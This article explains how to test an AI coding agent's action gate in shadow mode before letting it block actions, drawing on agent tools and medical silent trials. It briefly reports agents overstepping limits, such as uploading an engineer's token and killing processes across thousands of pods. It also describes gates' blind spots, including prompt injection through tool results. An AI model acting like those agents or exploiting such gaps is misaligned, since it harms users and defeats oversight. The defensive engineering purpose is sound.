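# Testing an AI agent's action gate in shadow mode before letting it block

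## What an action gate does and what shadow mode can measure

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer system, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work for hours. Few people read every command an agent runs in that time, and some commands do lasting damage, such as deleting a colleague's work or sending a password to a public website. One safeguard is an action gate, a rule set or model that checks an agent's proposed action before it runs and can allow it, block it or refer it to a person.

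Gates make mistakes too, and a team that turns one on without testing it will find out about them from colleagues' complaints, if at all. Shadow mode lets the team test the gate first. The gate runs on live work and logs its verdicts, but every action proceeds as if the gate were absent. Under enforcement, the verdicts take effect. A team can learn a good deal about enforcement from a shadow run, though less than it might expect from the size of the log.

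### Where the gate sits

Agents of this kind work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex. The agent program sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to call a named tool with specific arguments, such as a shell command to run. The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a message with no tool call. In an example from Anthropic, a user wants the failing tests in one file fixed. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. This small job takes five tool calls, and larger ones take dozens or hundreds. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, made up of many such actions.

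The model requests actions, and the surrounding program executes them. The gate checks each request before execution, when the program already has a full description of the action. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) divides this work between a decision point, which evaluates the call against a policy, and an enforcement point, which requests the decision and acts on it. Shadow mode keeps the decision point running but disconnects the enforcement point.

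A gate can be as simple as the one defined in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a fixed function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of a database that returns either "allow" or "reject". When the gate rejects a call, the agent receives a structured message (the denial) in place of the tool's result, and may then plan again. Other gates use a language model as the judge, because fixed rules handle some questions poorly, such as whether a user who asked to tidy up old branches also meant the shared copies.

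Ordinary access control determines which data and systems an agent may reach. A gate checks what the agent is about to do with them, so it can stop an agent that is allowed to read a customer file from mailing it to a stranger. Because it judges actions, a gate needs more than two verdicts. It can let an action run unchanged, block it, or refer it to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves referral for actions that are lawful but consequential. If the gate crashes or times out, there is no verdict, and the designer has to choose what happens then. A fail-closed system refuses the action, while a fail-open system lets it run. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open so that a bug in a gate does not block an action.

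### Two gates in use

Claude Code's gate is called auto mode. Anthropic made it the standard setting for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), and newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in it on every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through a fixed order of checks, and the first match decides. The user's and the organisation's permission rules come first, and they can block an action, allow it, or refer it to a person. Claude Code sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one covering every Python command. Next, read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory are allowed automatically, with a few exceptions. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network operations, go to a classifier, a second model whose only task is to judge them.

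According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second runs only if the filter flags the action, and it reasons through the same input before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the second stage, which takes more time and compute, rarely runs.

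Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and a file of standing project instructions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own prose, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, which can include web pages or files where an attacker has planted instructions. Leaving these out also hides where information came from. If an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the number came from a database query or the model made it up. Anthropic has since filled some gaps in other ways. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the repository and sends the result to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the review as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

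When the gate blocks an action, it returns a reason to the agent, usually the name of the rule the action matched. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, by contrast judges only Codex's requests to leave its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the agent needs to do something like edit a file outside its permitted folders or contact a blocked website, it asks for approval, and Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale. If it approves, the action runs; if it denies, the main agent is told to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user. Three consecutive denials,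 or ten within the last fifty reviews of the same turn, interrupt the turn. The user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users waive that kind of denial.

The case for a separate reviewer rests on incentives. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) points out that training optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer has a narrower role. It receives a compact transcript that includes tool outputs and can make its own read-only checks, so it may well have the query that produced that job number. By Anthropic's reasoning, this access also makes it more exposed to hostile text.

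Both designs let most actions pass without review by a model, so a rate depends on whether it is calculated over all actions or only the reviewed ones. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues show 720 of 10,000 actions reaching the reviewer. A rate per reviewed action is then about fourteen times the same rate per action. A shadow run of such a reviewer would also contain no verdicts on the other 9,280 actions.

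### Right and wrong verdicts

Whether an action is acceptable usually depends on the authorization scope, the set of actions and targets that the user's request permits, as well as on the command itself. For example, Anthropic instructs its classifier that a request to clean up a repository does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a named branch does, even though the command may be identical. An organisation can also forbid some actions regardless of what the user asks for.

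Once someone has decided which actions were acceptable, every verdict falls into one of four cells. The numbers below are invented. "Flags" covers both blocks and referrals, since either stops the action.

| | Unacceptable actions | Acceptable actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate flags the action | 16 (correct stop) | 49 (false positive) | 65 |
| Gate lets it through | 4 (false negative) | 931 (correct pass) | 935 |
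| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the gate flags (49 of 980, or 5%). The false-negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through (4 of 20, or 20%). Prevalence is the share of proposed actions that are unacceptable (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged actions that are unacceptable (16 of 65, or about 25%). About three in four flags are therefore wrong, even though the gate flags only 5% of acceptable actions.

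The cause is prevalence. Write *p* for prevalence, *a* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the false-negative rate, and then

precision = *p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

If prevalence falls from 2% to 0.2%, as it might if the agent became more careful, the same gate's precision drops to about 3%, and the people who deal with its flags would find it nearly useless. A precision figure from one company's traffic is therefore a poor guide to precision at another. The two error rates carry over somewhat better, though they also change with the kind of work.

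### What a shadow run records

The practice is older than AI agents. SELinux, a security module that restricts what programs on a Linux machine may do, has a permissive mode. Red Hat's *SELinux States and Modes* says that in this mode the system logs denials as if it were enforcing its policy but denies nothing. Oracle's *Setting SELinux Modes* adds that this lets an administrator see which actions enforcement would have stopped. According to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*, the system records each denial message only once in this mode, so the number of log lines is not the number of operations that enforcement would have blocked, which matters to anyone designing a log for agents.

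Action gates for agents have also adopted shadow mode. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a system that evaluates a log-only policy against every request, keeps the result out of the real decision and counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. An operator can test one new policy this way while older ones keep blocking. Shaw's system has an "observe" setting that records two decisions for a call the policy would deny, DENY as the policy's verdict and ALLOW as the decision that took effect. Such an entry is a would-be block, an action that the gate flagged in shadow mode and would have stopped under enforcement. The medical counterpart is the silent trial, in which a model runs on current patients and clinicians do not see its output. Because flagged actions still run, a shadow gate protects nobody, and the team has to keep its existing safeguards.

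A shadow run records the gate's verdicts on real work, including the odd internal tools and half-finished requests that no test set contains. These verdicts can expose misconfiguration. For example, Anthropic lists pushes to an organisation's own repositories among the most common false positives of auto mode, which stop once an administrator has named those repositories as trusted. In a shadow log, they would appear as a cluster of would-be blocks against one destination. A model-based check also adds a round trip before an action can start, and a team can measure that delay under its own load, along with how often the gate returns no verdict. The team can also count would-be blocks by rule, tool and session to work out how many interruptions or referrals it might have to handle.

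A shadow run cannot by itself show which verdicts were right. The log fills in only the right-hand column of the table, 65 flagged and 935 passed, and the cells to its left stay empty until somebody labels the actions. AWS accordingly ties precision and recall (the share of unacceptable actions caught, or one minus the false-negative rate) to labelled data, and suggests classifying samples by hand where there is none. It also offers a simpler signal for promoting a policy. If the count of changed decisions stays at zero, enforcement will not block current traffic. That is true, but the count would also stay at zero for a policy that never matched anything.

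The log also lacks dangers that did not occur during the run. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful and the run covers 5,000 actions. The chance that the log contains no such action is about 61%, and if it does contain one, a single case is far too little to estimate a false-negative rate. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's internal traffic undersampled the rare dangerous scenarios, so they used synthetic cases to test for them. Deliberate attacks are even harder to measure in shadow mode, since an attacker may not have turned up yet.

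Finally, the log does not record what the agent would have done after a denial. In shadow mode the flagged action runs, and its result goes into the next prompt. Under enforcement that prompt would have contained a denial instead. According to Anthropic, the agent then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So after the first would-be block in a session, the log records a different course of events from the one enforcement would have produced. Where the log shows five flagged uploads to the same server, the agent might have been denied once and then found a harmless alternative. It could equally have been denied three times in a row, at which point auto mode would have stopped and called for the user, even in an overnight run when the user is asleep.

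## Setting up the shadow run and fixing the pass criteria in advance

A shadow log predicts what will happen under enforcement only if the team later enforces the same gate, and that gate checks the same information at the same moment. Most of the setup is meant to ensure this. The team also has to decide what result would justify enforcement before anyone reads the log.

### Freezing the gate and its inputs

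The first step is to fix the version of everything that can alter a verdict. For a rule-based gate, that means the rules and their order. For a gate that uses a language model, it also means the model, its prompt, the list of trusted destinations and any score threshold. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for a system that screens messages to and from its customer-facing agents, but not the actions the agents take in between. Applying a policy copies its lists of allowed and blocked requests into a snapshot, which later edits do not change. To change a policy, engineers clone it, edit the clone and test it as a new candidate. The same snapshot then runs in shadow mode, in a limited rollout that enforces the policy, and in full use.

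*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling companies' agents, recommends using the same policy hashes (short fingerprints that identify an exact version) and the same log format in shadow and blocking modes. Anyone can then match the enforced policy to the evidence for it. If the team fixes a fault partway through the run, the result is a new gate, and the count of days starts again. The log should also include the agent's version, since a new model may propose different actions.

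The shadow gate also has to receive the same inputs it will have under enforcement, because a gate that reads a fuller transcript is in effect a different gate. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier performed worse on a test set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

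It is better to capture the shadow gate's inputs before an action starts, and run the gate on them during the action, than to run it overnight on the day's logs. An overnight run delays nobody, but it can miss risks that were present only before the action. For example, if a command discards unsaved work, a gate that checks the repository that night will find nothing at risk because the work is already gone.

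Existing permission rules can keep actions from reaching the gate. A shadow run has to ignore the broadest of these rules when selecting the gate's inputs, as auto mode does, or the log will lack the commands that could do the most damage. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The shadow run also needs to use the same size limit as enforcement. Uber's system rejects prompts over its limit, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before the model reads them. A shadow setup with a higher limit would record ordinary verdicts on prompts that enforcement would reject.

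### What to log, and who may see it

Each proposed action needs a record with at least these fields:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| The action with its full arguments | Deciding later whether it was acceptable |
| The context the gate received | Replaying the case, and seeing what the gate had to go on |
| Verdict, matching rule and score | Grouping would-be blocks and trying other thresholds |
| Time taken, and any timeout or error | Telling a slow gate from a wrong one |
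| Versions of gate, policy and agent | Keeping results from different gates apart |
| What happened to the action | Confirming that shadow mode really let it run |

It is easy to leave the gate's score out of the log, and hard to recover it later. AWS records a guardrail's confidence score next to the policy's threshold, so a team can see how scores are distributed across its traffic before choosing a final threshold.

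Timeouts need their own code. OpenAI reports them separately from denials in Auto-review and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. In shadow mode a slow verdict delays nothing, so it is easy to count a block as a success when it would have come too late. Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce*, part of the manual for a tool that screens AI traffic on employees' machines, says that an interaction proceeds unchanged if the verdict doesn't arrive in time. In such a fail-open system, a correct "block" after the deadline is a miss. The shadow run should therefore apply the enforcement deadline and log both the timeout and the late verdict. Average response times won't reveal late verdicts. In Uber's load tests on a single processor, the median stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds as traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, but the 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104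 milliseconds, exceeding the 100-millisecond objective.

A log this detailed collects the secrets that the gate is meant to protect. Wazuh masks matched values in its findings. Pal and colleagues keep identifiers and aggregate measurements in their routine metrics but leave out raw prompts and responses. They retain text only as a sample, minimised or redacted, with restricted access and a deletion date. However, a reviewer who sees only a masked value cannot tell a live password from a placeholder in a test file. One compromise is to keep the full record briefly, under tight access, for the actions that someone will label.

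Neither the agent nor, where possible, its users should see the verdicts. Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, has a security check called *Pod Security Admission* with two modes that let a violation through. "Audit" adds a note to the audit log, while "warn" shows the user a warning. Only audit suits a shadow run, because a warned user may rephrase the request or give up on it. An agent may react in the same way if a note about a would-be block appears in its next prompt. Visibility makes sense for some other controls. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) shows people their usage during shadow mode, and for a usage limit it may be fine if they cut back in response. For an action gate, the team can announce the trial but keep the individual verdicts to itself.

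### How long to run it

Published advice on how long to run in shadow mode varies widely. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026), which presents an open-source gate for coding agents, suggests a few sessions. AWS asks for "days or weeks" of real traffic. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction FAQ*, on rules that block risky behaviour by Windows programs, gives about 30 days as a good baseline. A few sessions will expose a rule that flags the developer's own project folder, but they probably won't include a month-end billing job.

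Even a 30-day shadow run can miss infrequent jobs. If it starts on a random day, it has about a one-in-three chance of including a quarterly job and about a one-in-twelve chance of including a yearly one. The team can list its scheduled jobs in advance, then either run the missing ones on purpose or keep the gate in shadow mode for them after blocking is turned on for everything else.

The shadow run should also include software updates. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, the US standards agency's advice on tools that let only approved programs run, recommends testing how these tools react to changes such as installing an update. Microsoft describes a rule that starts blocking a program it used to allow because the new version has not yet built up a reputation. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be at least one release and one round of dependency upgrades. The team should also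 fix the end date in advance, because if it stops when the results look good, it will tend to stop during a lucky stretch.

### Flagged actions still run

When a shadow gate flags a dangerous action, the action happens anyway. NIST warns that a whitelisting tool in audit mode can log malware as it runs but can't stop it. In Wazuh's monitor mode, a key typed into a prompt reaches the AI provider unchanged. Agents can do comparable harm with no attacker involved. Anthropic records one agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted migrations against a production database. In a further case, auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across some two thousand pods (groups of software containers) and deleting the machines running training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A gate in shadow mode would have logged those actions and let them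 proceed.

The team therefore needs other protection during the run, and whatever it chooses will alter the data.

A sandbox limits damage regardless of the gate's verdict, including damage from actions the gate cannot check. CNCF points out that Prempti can check the command that compiles a program and the command that starts it, but not what the program then does. A sandbox can also bias the results, because the agent reacts to it. An agent that can't reach the network gets an error and tries something else, so the log will contain fewer completed uploads and more workarounds. If the sandbox is a copy of the real system filled with invented data, pushes to the organisation's own repositories may not occur, and neither will the false positives they cause. With a gate like Auto-review, moving the sandbox boundary also changes which actions get a verdict. OpenAI advises teams with too many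 mundane reviews to adjust the boundary, for example by making a scratch folder writable. It is better to make such changes before the run than during it. None of these effects distort the results if the same sandbox will stay in place under enforcement.

Existing permissions can stay in force too, such as read-only database accounts and prompts that ask a person to approve each command. The prompts are weaker protection than they look. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment and swapped the text of one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them refused it. (Nothing dangerous could run, because the command behind the prompt was unchanged.)

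Permission checks that run before the gate bias the log by removing actions the gate would have judged. Suppose an agent attempts ten deletions and a read-only account refuses eight. The gate then judges only the other two, which are not a random sample. Having the gate judge every proposal first, and logging both its verdict and the permission result, avoids this bias. AWS separates what a policy recognises from what enforcing it would add. It counts a "match" whenever a log-only policy fires and a "flip" only if that policy would have changed the decision. AWS calculates flips separately for each log-only policy, so if two policies would each deny the same request, adding their totals counts that request twice.

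A few irreversible actions, such as publishing credentials or deleting backups, are harmful enough to block from the first day. AWS and many whitelisting tools can enforce some rules while only logging matches for others. Microsoft lists three Windows rules that organisations can typically enforce without an audit period, including one against stealing credentials from the process that stores them, and says to audit all the others first. It still recommends extensive testing of one of the three wherever a particular management program is in use. *VeriWeave Govern* similarly proposes that agent deployments enforce unambiguous denials early and have people review consequential actions.

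The list should be short because its rules go live untested. For example, one of Prempti's rules denies any shell command containing "| bash" to stop agents from piping downloaded code straight into a shell, but it would also deny a harmless search for that text in a file. Actions on the list are actually denied instead of being logged as would-be blocks, and each denial affects everything the agent does later in the session. The team should therefore mark those sessions in the log and analyze them separately. The gate should still evaluate the listed actions in parallel. Otherwise its record will lack the worst proposals, and the agent will look safer than it is.

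### Writing down the pass criteria

The people who decide whether to enforce a gate are often the people who built it, and they can find a reason for either decision in weeks of data. The team should therefore write down the pass criteria before the shadow run starts. Uber sets thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and latency in advance, and keeps the old policy if a candidate fails. The team's written criteria should also specify the test window, the grounds for excluding data, who settles disputed cases and how to revert. They should state what the team will conclude if the gate flags nothing.

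Wu (2026), an independent researcher, reports that outcome in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*. Wu's system is an observer rather than an action gate. It reads the finished output of AI agents, such as daily digests, and looks for internal errors that a model has turned into fluent, false content. In one earlier incident, a model had written up a captured error page as a "platform crisis". Five fixed text rules scan each output. If one fires, a language model judges the output and must quote its evidence word for word, or the accusation is dropped. In shadow mode, the verdicts appear only in a labelled part of a report. In enforcing mode, they lower quality scores and page a person.

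Wu registered three conditions for the switch to blocking before reading the shadow data. Every recurring false positive had to be fixed. The observer needed either at least one confirmed catch or a window with no flags. Quiet days had to involve almost no calls to the language model.

The first production run, on 29 June, revealed a systematic false positive: a rule against repeated boilerplate fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. Under enforcement, it would have fired every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the registered window opened the next. The observer flagged nothing for 26 days. All three conditions held, though the second did so only because a window with no flags counted as meeting it, and Wu enabled enforcing mode from 25 July. The analysis covers 12 of the planned 14 enforcing days, and the observer again flagged nothing. Wu excluded the first day,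 26 July, because its log entry lacked the field that records the mode, which Wu added later that day. The last day is missing because of a machine shutdown.

With no flags, precision is zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined. Wu could also have truthfully reported "no false positives in 38 days", which would have sounded like a success, but a second registered document had committed Wu to treating a period without flags as absence of evidence. Wu dates that document to 31 July, after collection of the enforcing data had begun but before anyone had read them. By 5 October the log held 56 more enforcing entries, still without a verdict.

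Silence like this can mean that there was nothing to catch or that the observer could not catch it, and the offline tests do little to show which. The observer caught all six known bad outputs, which its rules were built to catch, and flagged none of the four good ones. It missed all four bad outputs of kinds that no rule covered. With so few cases, even a true false-positive rate of 50% would produce no false flags on four good outputs about one time in sixteen. One operator, working with an AI assistant, built the observer, labelled the cases and judged the results, all on a single system. On 28 September Wu also found that the observer had been reading only the last section for any source that ran more than once a day, so some of the output from those quiet weeks had never reached it.

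The second condition was therefore too easy to meet, since an observer that could detect nothing would have met it. Wu defends it by arguing that waiting indefinitely for a catch is also a bias, and that changing one setting reverses the switch. This argument is weaker for an action gate, because its errors interrupt work directly. A gate's owner can set a stricter condition without waiting for a real incident, by requiring the gate to catch planted cases.

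### Checking that the gate is connected

Wu also logged ten faults in the observer itself during the study, and three of them would have spoiled the switch to enforcing mode or the evidence for it. First, the launch script never loaded the file that held the mode setting, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode even when the setting was "on". Second, the production log contained test data, because automated tests had run on the production machine and added invented failures to the score history about three times a day for roughly two months. Wu found both faults while preparing for the switch. Third, enforcing mode at first produced the same scores as shadow mode, because the program added verdicts to its list of anomalies after it had already built the prompt for the quality score. The reports were nevertheless labeled as if verdicts affected scoring. A code audit caught this on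 the first enforcing day.

Commercial tools leave room for similar mistakes. Wazuh has two switches, one in the policy and one for each machine, and blocking starts only when both are on. Under its default policy, the count of interactions it would have blocked is always zero because every rule is set only to log. In some older versions, several components keep blocking while the console shows the machine as only monitored. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* reports the saved version of a policy separately from the enforced one, so an administrator can see when a change has taken effect.

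Wu uses a test called sabotage to find rules that do nothing. Wu's system once had 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months. For each of the six known bad outputs, a test program disables the one rule that should catch it and runs the case again. The bad output must now get through, which confirms that the rule had been catching it. All six got through. But offline tests like this cannot reveal a broken switch. The observer passed its offline detection tests on 29 June, more than three weeks before Wu discovered that the switch did not work.

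For an action gate, the planted cases should travel the whole live path:

1. For each rule, write one proposal that the gate must flag and a similar one that it must allow.
2. Send both through the agent program in shadow mode. Check that the log holds the right verdicts and that both actions ran.
3. Disable the rule and repeat. The flag should disappear.
4. Restore the rule, turn on enforcement for a test session and repeat. The flagged action should not run, and the agent should receive a denial.

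The targets have to be harmless, such as a dummy password and a server that the team owns. A model-based gate may need several runs per case because its verdicts can vary. Its rules can also overlap, so a case that stays flagged after step 3 may have matched a second rule, which the tester has to disable too. Every planted case needs a tag in the log, or it will end up in the error rates, as Wu's test data nearly did. Step 2 is worth repeating throughout the window, because if the gate catches a planted upload on day 20, the lack of other flags that day at least doesn't mean the gate had stopped working.

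## What silent trials of medical AI have taught

By 2019, hospitals were running silent trials, the medical counterpart of shadow mode, and their published results include failures that anyone testing an action gate can learn from. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this stage after developers have built a model and tested it on past records, and before a clinical study in which doctors see the model's output and may act on it. Reporting guidelines exist for the stages before and after the silent trial, but the silent trial itself has had much less attention.

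### What a hospital tries to learn

A test on past records shows how well a model would have sorted past patients, but not whether the hospital's live systems deliver the right inputs or whether nurses have time for the alerts. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses for a silent trial, such as choosing risk thresholds, dealing with data security and testing how the model fits into the staff's work.

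*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes a three-month silent period for Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening, organ-damaging response to infection. The team set the alert threshold based on precision and workload, and agreed that up to four high-risk alerts an hour was the right volume for the one nurse who would receive them. Clinical leaders then checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay. They had instructions to contact the care team if a patient under review needed immediate action.

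*An Implementation Science Framework to Develop a Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes how a Mayo Clinic team used silent mode mainly to count alerts. From July to October 2019, the team ran two versions of an alert for an inherited cholesterol disorder without showing them to clinicians. One fired when a clinician opened the patient's record, and the other when a new cholesterol result arrived. The counts gave the team a first measure of the alert burden at each site.

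### A file format that broke a kidney model

Kwong and colleagues built a model to identify, from ultrasound images, which infants' kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. The infants had hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve without treatment. Doctors usually follow these infants with ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have painful tests that involve radiation.

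The team trained and tested the model on 1,643 kidney records from 294 patients. On the 20% of the data held back for testing, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so a perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 92% of true cases (its sensitivity) and had a false-positive rate of 31%.

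From August to December 2020, the team ran the model silently on new patients. On 523 kidneys, 136 of them obstructed, its AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100%, and a team with a target for sensitivity alone would have passed it.

The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old against 61 in the original data. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% against 36%). The original images were processed JPEG files, whereas the new ones were PNG files, only some of which had been processed.

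The team first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, which improved the AUROC only slightly. Putting the new images through the original processing steps did not solve the format problem either. The team then saved the processed images as JPEG files and read them back in. The AUROC rose to 0.85 with age and side included, and to 0.84 with images alone. The differences in age and side were statistically significant but contributed little to the failure.

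The team had found this repair by working on the silent data, so the 0.85 was not an independent result. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on new patients. The AUROC was 0.92 with images alone and 0.91 with age and side added. All these tests judged the model by whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

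Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing population differences before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. Comparing file formats would have helped here much more than comparing ages. An action gate can fail in the same way. Suppose its developers tested it on shell commands stored as single lines of text, but the live agent program sends each command as a list of separate arguments. A rule that looks for a phrase spanning two arguments would never match. The team might then spend weeks investigating why its engineers' work differs from the test set, when the actual cause is the command format.

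### Live data and stored data

Even when the format is right, live inputs can differ from the stored records of the same events. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured this difference at the University of Michigan. Their model estimated each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. They ran it silently from July 2020 to June 2021 on 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of which led to an infection.

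The AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on stored records from the year before. To find out why it fell, the researchers waited until the hospital's research database held the full records for the silent year, then ran the same model on those. This gave 0.783. The total drop therefore splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The first bracket is the effect of a new year, with different patients and the COVID-19 pandemic. The second is the effect of live data. On this measure, live data accounted for the whole drop, though the drop was small enough to be due to chance. But the accuracy of the risk estimates themselves, as opposed to their ranking, got worse mostly because of the change of year.

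Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and stored versions at least once. Medication history mattered most. Replacing the live values with the stored ones for the first half of the year raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and most of the patients whose two scores differed widely had been in hospital during those failures. Staff would have noticed the fall in precision, from 3.6% to 2.6%, more than the drop in AUROC, because it meant about 38 alerted patients per infection instead of 28.

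A team testing a gate can copy this method with little effort. It runs the frozen gate on live actions, then runs it again on the stored records of the same actions. Since the gate and the actions are the same, any systematic difference in verdicts comes from differences between the live and stored inputs. A model-based gate may also give different verdicts on identical inputs, so the team needs to know how often that happens.

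Other silent trials have run into similar faults. CHARTwatch, an early warning system for hospital wards, began its silent run in November 2019. According to *From compute to care*, the hospital changed its blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, during the run, and the developers had to rescale the values. They also found faults in the database connections that supplied medication data and nurses' notes, and removed both inputs with no loss of performance. The pandemic then extended the silent run, planned for four months, by another six.

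Systems built on newer AI agents can lose accuracy too. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads clinical notes for side effects in which the immune system attacks the patient's own organs. In a three-month silent run in 2025, it processed 884 notes and did somewhat worse than on past records. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases. The system matched human reviewers on the severity of side effects in 62% of notes and on their cause in 87%.

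### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a model reaching hospitals before it was independently tested. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong and colleagues, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

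The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and generated alerts for 6,971 patients (18% of the total). Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 17% and a precision of 12%.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap between that and Michigan's lower figure to different definitions of a correct prediction. Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. A model can score well under Epic's definition by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, especially since this version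 used antibiotics as an input. An action gate that reads the user's messages could similarly get credit for problems the user had already caught, for example by flagging an upload just after the user has typed "don't send that anywhere".

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do that, but the model would then miss more than 67% of cases. Changing the threshold cannot improve the AUROC, because the AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

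*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version of the Epic sepsis model scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside evaluations. The lowest score is worse than guessing. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

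In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

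| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth had the lowest false-positive rate, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

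The results also depend on the unit of counting. The table counts a visit as a catch if any score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold. But the model produces a score every 15 minutes, and only 19% to 31% of the individual scores from patients who later developed sepsis passed the same thresholds. A gate's results can likewise be counted by session or by action. If an agent makes five forbidden uploads in one session and the gate flags one of them, it has caught 100% of the bad sessions and 20% of the bad actions.

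Even this better evaluation came after deployment. The second version was already triggering alerts, while the first ran silently for comparison. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. Live alerts may also have changed when doctors ordered the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis cases. The same problem arises whenever a team measures a system already in use. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

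### The case for local tests, and what they leave out

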